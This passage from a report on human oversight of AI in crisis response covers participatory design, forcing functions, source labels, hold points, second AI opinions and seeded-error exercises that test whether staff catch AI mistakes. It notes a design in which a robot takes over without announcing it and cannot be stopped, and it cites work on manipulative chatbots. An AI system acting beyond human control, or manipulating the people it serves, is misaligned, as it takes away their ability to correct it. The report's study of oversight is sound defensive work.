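- whether a robot may take over the task if the place becomes too dangerous.

These agreements define roles on a small scale. They also let people choose between information synthesis and recommendations in advance, when they have time to think, though Leijnse notes that some may not know which they prefer.

Participation changed the design. Leijnse had been thinking mainly about robots until three researchers in a focus group turned the discussion towards messages on a device. In later interviews, a fire service commander was mostly concerned with the accident's effects on the surroundings, while a team leader was mostly concerned with the crew working at its source. A designer who had spoken only to the commander could have built a good map of the gas cloud that did little to help the crew working next to the barrels.

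Thirteen firefighters and 11 researchers contributed to the work. After going through the scenario, participants used a seven-point scale to rate statements about the agreements, including whether they expected the design to lead to good decisions. Leijnse concludes that tailoring the agent probably improves team performance significantly. But the ratings record what people expected, which is weaker evidence than a count of right and wrong decisions in an exercise. The trauma doctors, for example, rated information synthesis more highly than their results clearly justified.

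The thesis acknowledges weaknesses in the design. A firefighter who needs both hands for a barrel may not be able to respond to a message on a tablet. Once the firefighter has allowed the robot to take over, the system doesn't announce when it will do so, and the firefighter can't stop it. Firefighters who agree in advance also need a way to withdraw that agreement, because someone who agreed at the fire engine may see a good reason to refuse ten minutes later, such as a colleague lying in the robot's path.

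### Who is missing from the room

Design should involve commanders and the people who operate the tool, check its sources and keep the log, since commanders rarely do those jobs themselves. It should also involve the dispatchers and field crews who act on the output, and the deputies who take charge overnight. Neighbouring agencies should take part too if they will receive the same forecast in a different form.

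The trauma study shows how easily design research can miss a group of users. At the hospital, senior surgical trainees or fellows lead resuscitations jointly with an emergency physician, and the researchers sent their survey to both junior and senior doctors. Yet 18 of the 19 respondents were senior physicians and the other was a fellow, and the nine interviews had almost the same mix. In the experiment, 16 of the 35 participants were surgical residents, who are still in training. One resident worried about being more afraid to contradict the AI in a real emergency, assuming it had learned from the best standard. A design group made up only of senior physicians might never raise that problem.

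No citizens took part in the ASSISTANCE work, only firefighters and researchers, although Leijnse lists citizens as having an interest in health, safety and transparency. If the wind changes, gas may drift into a nearby street, and residents might want the system to warn them at the same time as the fire crew.

*From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026) addresses this gap for a proposed AI tool that would assess wildfire risk in Los Angeles County. It aims to document how community evidence leads to specific design requirements before decisions about the model and interface become final. The timing matters because residents who first see a risk map when it is finished can object to its colours, but are too late to get missing information, such as whether households own a car, included.

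Residents have a stronger claim to influence choices that depend on values than to help arrange a commander's screen, where their input isn't needed. Those choices include which districts get help first and what a warning should say to someone who cannot leave alone. The people who are hardest to reach may have the most at stake. One researcher admitted to Delgado and colleagues that the team had started with people it could easily contact and left out those it most wanted to benefit.

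Bringing people of different ranks together to design a system creates a further difficulty, because they still have power over one another. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) stresses that participatory design should deal with power within each group of participants as well as between participants and designers. In the ASSISTANCE scenario, for example, the firefighter and the team leader set up the work agreement together, including whether the leader will receive the warnings. A junior firefighter who would rather keep them private may find it hard to tell the leader so.

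Some simple precautions probably help. Faas and colleagues had people write down their experiences and ideas alone before discussing them as a group, and Leijnse interviewed the commander and the team leader separately. An agency could hold separate first sessions for each rank, then present the results anonymously at a joint meeting. A senior person still approves the final design, so these steps don't remove the inequality. But the agency can record which objections that person overruled and why, so that a call-taker's warning about a threshold is still on record when the agency makes the purchase.

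### Experts with no time to spare

The people with the most relevant experience are often the hardest to recruit. Sixty of the 79 doctors who received the trauma survey did not answer it, and the researchers chose an online experiment partly because a live simulation would have required clinicians to be in the hospital. Those who volunteer may be unusually interested in AI or unusually hostile to it.

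Designers sometimes use substitutes for participants. Delgado and colleagues describe one project in which selected participants trained models to make decisions in their place, because nobody could vote a hundred times a day. Other researchers have used language models to generate the answers of imaginary users. These substitutes may be good enough for routine preferences, but they are a poor replacement for observation, because a model of a dispatcher is unlikely to reveal a local workaround that no one has written down.

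Designers would do better to fit participation into time that agencies already set aside. Observing a shift takes little extra time from the people working it, and an annual flood exercise can include a prototype. Other steps do need extra hours, but perhaps fewer than managers fear. The four workshops on grading took four hours from each of 12 people, or 48 hours in total, the equivalent of six eight-hour shifts. A control room would have to pay for cover, and it should use some of those hours for a timed rehearsal, since it took doctors working against a clock to show that a third of the trauma recommendations arrived late.

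## What helps people catch AI errors in the time they have?

If a timed rehearsal shows that an agency's staff miss errors, the agency needs a way to help them catch more. Every remedy takes time, whether a few seconds per decision or a day of training beforehand. One of the simplest is to have people give their own judgement before they see the AI's advice.

### Judging before seeing the advice

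This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think as they decide. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) ran an influential early test with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

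Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs. They either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 42% | 49% |
| **Suggestion and explanation at once** | 56% | 8% |
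| **Forcing designs** | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, though people without AI still did much better. The 27% figure combines all three designs, which did not differ significantly, so it isn't specific to judging first.

Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the table implies that when it was right, people with immediate explanations chose correctly about 72% of the time and people with forcing designs about 67%. Forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when it was right. At those rates, they would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time (5 ÷ 24). The five-point loss could easily be due to chance, so 21% is not a rule for choosing a design. But an agency with a very accurate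 system should check how much good advice its staff reject before it adopts a forcing design.

Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others. Later results are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI advice in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

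Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice has a clearer effect on time. In the smaller experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under a timer took 56 seconds per case when they judged first and 39 seconds when they saw the advice first. At those speeds, one person would get through about 64 cases an hour instead of 92. Accuracy was similar (0.75 when judging first, 0.72 when seeing the advice first), but judging first reduced over-reliance from 0.56 to 0.42. An exploratory analysis of their second experiment suggests that judging first may help mainly those who over-rely, so an agency might ask only them to do it.

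A crisis team could limit the time needed by asking one planner to write down an estimate before the model's figure appears. This fits the trauma display experiment, in which most people formed a view before the advice appeared and few switched to a wrong recommendation.

This is harder to do with a summary, because nobody can guess the contents of 400 emergency calls. But a flood officer could spend a minute listing the places most likely to need help, such as the care home and the campsite, and then check whether the summary mentions them. This variant is only a suggestion, but it is meant to catch omissions, which ordinary advice-taking experiments rarely measure.

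### Labels that stay with the report

A source label states which parts of a report AI produced, from which sources, and what a person has checked. On a flood summary it might read:

- **Written by AI:** the list of locations and the estimate of 60 people trapped
- **Sources:** 397 of 400 calls, the latest from 14:10; three calls not transcribed
- **Human check:** the duty officer read the summary but listened to no calls

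The second line would give readers a reason to look for the three missing calls. The third is more useful than "reviewed by the duty officer", which Whyte's experiments on cyber conflict suggest could make later readers check less carefully. Software could fill in the first two lines, so the officer would need only a few seconds for the third.

The label also has to stay with the finding when someone copies it. In the Chinese ship incident, the analyst used AI to put a chatbot's finding into a standard report, and a label attached only to the chatbot's answer could have been lost in that step. A safer design would make the label a required field in the report format and have each office that shortens the report keep it.

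Source labels are a proposal, and the closest evidence here is about explanations. According to *AI Watchdog*, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. A label that links to the recording of a call might meet that condition, but one that only names a database of 10,000 recordings would not.

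A label can also make a report look more trustworthy than it is. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people often treat an explanation as a general sign of competence without examining its content. One of their two explanation designs also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure, but people did no better with it than with the plain explanation. So a confidence score such as "82% confident" is probably less useful on a label than the age of the data.

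### Hold points before steps that are hard to undo

A hold point requires people to complete a check before they can continue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces forcing functions to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists, diagnostic "time-outs", and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

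For a boarding at sea, the condition for passing the hold point might be that someone who did not write the report has read the original intelligence about the cargo. The timing of the hold point matters as much as its wording. A hold point just before the boarding can still prevent the worst outcome, but by then people expect the operation to go ahead. One before the aircraft take off would leave more time and make it easier to say no.

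*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes mandatory human verification before lethal action, especially where non-combatants are likely to die. The rule is reasonable, but "verification" needs a definition. An officer can confirm in 20 seconds that a target is on the approved list, but confirming that the building is still a military site takes recent images and someone who can read them.

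Hold points are practical only if there are few of them. If an AI system produces 240 outputs a day, a ten-minute check on each would take 40 hours of staff time, while the same check before the day's three irreversible orders would take half an hour. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* also warns that too many interruptions can overload people and make their work worse. If every minor message needs a signature, staff will probably learn to sign without reading.

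### A second opinion from another AI

A second AI system seems an attractive way to check the first because it can read a case faster than any colleague. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people use advice from one, three or five AI models. Each of the 348 online participants made 50 predictions in one of three tasks: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. They answered alone, saw the AI advice, and then answered again. Each model was right in exactly 70% of cases.

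In two of the tasks, participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one. In the income task, for example, their final accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. Five advisers brought no further gain, and when the five split three to two, participants became less confident and no more accurate.

When all three advisers were wrong, participants who had started with the right answer kept it in only 21% to 42% of cases, depending on the task. When one of the three was right, they kept it in 60% to 75%. Each question had only two possible answers, so the dissenting adviser always agreed with the participant. People may therefore have needed an adviser who agreed with them more than a variety of views.

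Following a unanimous panel is reasonable, since advisers who agree are more likely to be right. Participants also accepted correct advice more often when it was unanimous. In the income task, they accepted it 90% of the time, compared with 46% when the advisers were split. Agreement is stronger evidence when the advisers make their mistakes independently. Three independent advisers that are each wrong 30% of the time will all be wrong in 2.7% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they always make the same mistakes, they will all be wrong in 30% of cases, and the second and third advisers will give false reassurance without adding any information.

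In a crisis, two AI systems may well share a mistake because they use the same source. If both had used the record that listed the school in Minab as a military site, both would probably have misidentified it. It would therefore be better to give the second system different evidence, such as recent satellite images, or to ask it for the best reason to think the first is wrong.

Tsuchiya and Baba measured accuracy, reliance and confidence but not speed, though reading three explanations must take longer than reading one. A team could save time by running the second system in the background and showing its answer only when it disagrees. But staff might then treat silence as agreement and be just as unwilling to trust their own correct answer.

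### Breaking the decision into steps

Another remedy is to divide a large judgement into smaller ones. *Structured AI decision-making in disaster management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that makes five decisions in order. It decides whether a social media post about a disaster is informative, what kind of need or damage it shows, and how severe the damage is. It then assesses damage from a satellite image and from a drone image. At each step, one model scores the possible answers, and a second, trained by trial and error, chooses an answer or requests more data.

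The system was right 88% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the 61 people who worked through the same kinds of questions, a gap of about 25 percentage points. The paper describes the system's accuracy as 38.93% higher, which is relative to the people's accuracy (88 ÷ 63.3).

The comparison provides little evidence about whether the system would outperform a disaster team, because only 12 of the participants were stakeholders in rescue or relief operations; the others were 30 volunteers and 19 disaster victims. It provides even less evidence about oversight, because the participants saw none of the AI's scores and so could not catch errors in them.

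The scoring also favoured the AI. To simplify the categories, the researchers counted minor damage as "major damage" in satellite images but as "no damage" in drone images. The AI learned these conventions from tens of thousands of examples, while participants had only a short training section. Someone who correctly saw a few missing roof tiles could still have got the answer wrong.

The study also does not show that the five steps themselves improved decisions, because the people and both of the systems it compared went through them. Dcruz and colleagues' system was right 88% of the time, compared with 82% for a simpler system that always took the highest-scoring answer. The improvement therefore comes from the second model's training, not from the steps.

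Some separate evidence supports dividing up work. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which users could more easily check and steer the AI's output when a data analysis was split into goals and assumptions they could edit. In a flood forecast, the steps might be the gauge readings, the predicted water level, the streets it would reach and the recommended evacuation zone. An officer who knows one gauge is broken can correct the first step without redoing the rest. If each step takes 20 seconds to check, all four take 80 seconds, which is feasible for one evacuation but not for every call in a busy queue.

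The disaster system's option to ask for more data is also worth copying. People used it in about 10% of their decisions and lost a point each time, while the trained AI never used it in the evaluation. In a real flood, asking for another drone image may be the best decision. Dcruz and colleagues say such a system must have safety mechanisms for irreversible decisions before anyone uses it in practice.

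### Training commanders

Training has the advantage of taking no time during a crisis. Besides a course on how AI works, proposals for training commanders include teaching them how gaps in a model's training data affect its output, rehearsing crises through role-play, and having them practise challenging the AI's recommendations. Some proposals also include a red team, an independent group that attacks the plan and its assumptions.

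In Skitka's flight experiment, training about over-reliance helped students resist wrong instructions but did not help them notice omissions. The West Point cadets' advantage probably came more from skill at the task than from knowledge of AI.

Medical research gives another reason not to rely on lessons alone. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which measures used at the moment of decision, such as checklists, improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. This is probably because people can know what a bias is without noticing it in their own decisions, as a tired commander may do with automation bias.

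The most useful training would probably combine knowledge of the threat with practice on the particular system's mistakes. Flood officers could review old forecasts, including several bad ones, say which they would have trusted, and then learn what the river did. This would give them feedback that ordinary shifts rarely provide. Commanders may still become overconfident after passing a course, so the agency should test their performance rather than count certificates.

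### An exercise with seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that organisers deliberately place in the AI output of an exercise. It allows an agency to find out whether its own staff catch errors with their own displays and at their own pace. An exercise could run as follows:

1. **Choose realistic errors.** The organisers take them from past incidents and near misses, and include an outdated record, a wrong recommendation and an important omission. They mix these with correct outputs and keep everything away from live systems.
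2. **Run it at real tempo.** The usual number of staff work with ringing phones and a growing queue, and at least one exercise takes place at night.
3. **Record the results.** Observers note which errors the team caught, how long each took, and how many correct outputs the team rejected. An error that someone notices after the order has gone out counts as missed.
4. **Find out why.** Perhaps nobody saw the error, or perhaps a junior officer saw it and didn't speak up. The first may call for a better display, the second for a clearer role.
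5. **Change something and repeat.** The agency revises its roles or displays and runs the exercise again with new errors, since staff will remember the old ones.

Mackiewicz also recommends after-action reports on where AI choices worked or failed, and these could supply errors for the next exercise.

Suppose a team handles 200 outputs, 20 of which contain deliberately planted errors. It catches 14 of the errors in time and wrongly rejects nine of the 180 correct outputs. If every mistake matters equally and the team replaces the bad outputs it catches with correct ones, it makes five fewer mistakes than it would by accepting every output.

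But organisers will usually seed errors at a higher rate than the system makes them in real use, because they need enough to count. If the real error rate is 2%, then 200 outputs contain four errors. At the same rates of detection and wrong rejection, the team would catch about three errors and reject about ten good outputs. Its checking would then do more harm than good, unless an average missed error was more than three times as harmful as an average wrong rejection. Organisers would miss this if they recorded only the errors the team caught.

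#### What a perfect score proves

Now suppose the team catches all 20 errors. Its true miss rate could still be about 14%. If *m* is the chance of missing any one error, and the errors are independent, the chance of catching all 20 is

(1 − *m*)^20

To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, the agency sets this equal to 0.05:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

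A team that misses about one error in seven would still get a perfect score in one exercise out of 20. If the team misses a single error, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to about 22%. A team would have to catch 59 errors out of 59 to show that its miss rate is below 5%, and 299 out of 299 to show that it is below 1%. A small agency could reach 59 by combining several exercises, as long as it doesn't change the system or the procedure between them.

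The errors also have to be independent. If five errors all come from one broken gauge, an officer who spots the first will find the other four. Twenty errors in four such groups are effectively four tests, and someone who catches them all could still have a miss rate of up to 53%.

Even 59 catches would not guarantee the same performance in a real emergency, because the exercise result is closer to a best case than to an average. Staff who know that an exercise contains planted mistakes will probably look harder for them, and organisers can plant only errors they have thought of.

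### When a check costs lives

The strongest practical objection to all these measures is that people may die while someone checks. Intervening can also be dangerous in itself. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of an F/A-18 catapult launch from an American aircraft carrier, during which the pilot must keep both hands off the control stick because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots must stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely.

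The catapult launch example shows that more human control is not always safer. But a launch is the same narrow task each time, and the navy can test the system thoroughly beforehand. An evacuation model may be used during a combination of broken gauges and blocked roads that nobody has tested.

The answer is to treat decisions differently according to how easily people can reverse them and what a delay costs.

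| | Delay costs little | Delay may cost lives |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to reverse** | Check a sample and correct mistakes later, as with next week's shelter rota | Act at once and check on the way, as with buses sent towards a threatened district |
| **Hard to reverse** | Use a hold point with no deadline, as with boarding a ship that can wait until tomorrow | Make a short check with a deadline and an agreed default, as with the evacuation order itself |

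A rough calculation can help to place a decision. Let *e* be the probability that the output is wrong, *c* the chance that the check catches the error, *H* the harm that catching it prevents, and *d* the harm from each minute of delay. Leaving aside the risk of rejecting good advice, a check of *t* minutes is worth making if

*e* × *c* × *H* > *d* × *t*

As an invented example, suppose an AI's output is wrong 10% of the time and a check catches half of the errors. If acting on an error would do 100 units of harm and each minute of delay does one, the check is worth doing if it takes less than five minutes. If a wrong boarding would do 1,000 units of harm and each minute of delay only 0.1, the check is worth doing even if it takes eight hours. In a suspected cardiac arrest, delay does more harm than acting on an error, so the dispatcher should start giving instructions for chest compressions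 while continuing to ask questions.

The harm from each minute of delay is rarely constant. In the levee example, checking does little harm until the latest time the order can be given, and after that more people may die with each minute of delay. A decision can also move to another cell of the table. For example, the buses are easy to recall until the road behind them floods.

Some decisions are irreversible and must be made in seconds, such as whether a Patriot crew should fire at what looks like an incoming missile. The crew has no time to get a second opinion or read a source label, so it depends on the software, identification signals and training it already has. If exercises show that crews still can't tell a false alarm from an attack, the commander has to decide in advance whether to let the system fire at all where friendly aircraft are flying.
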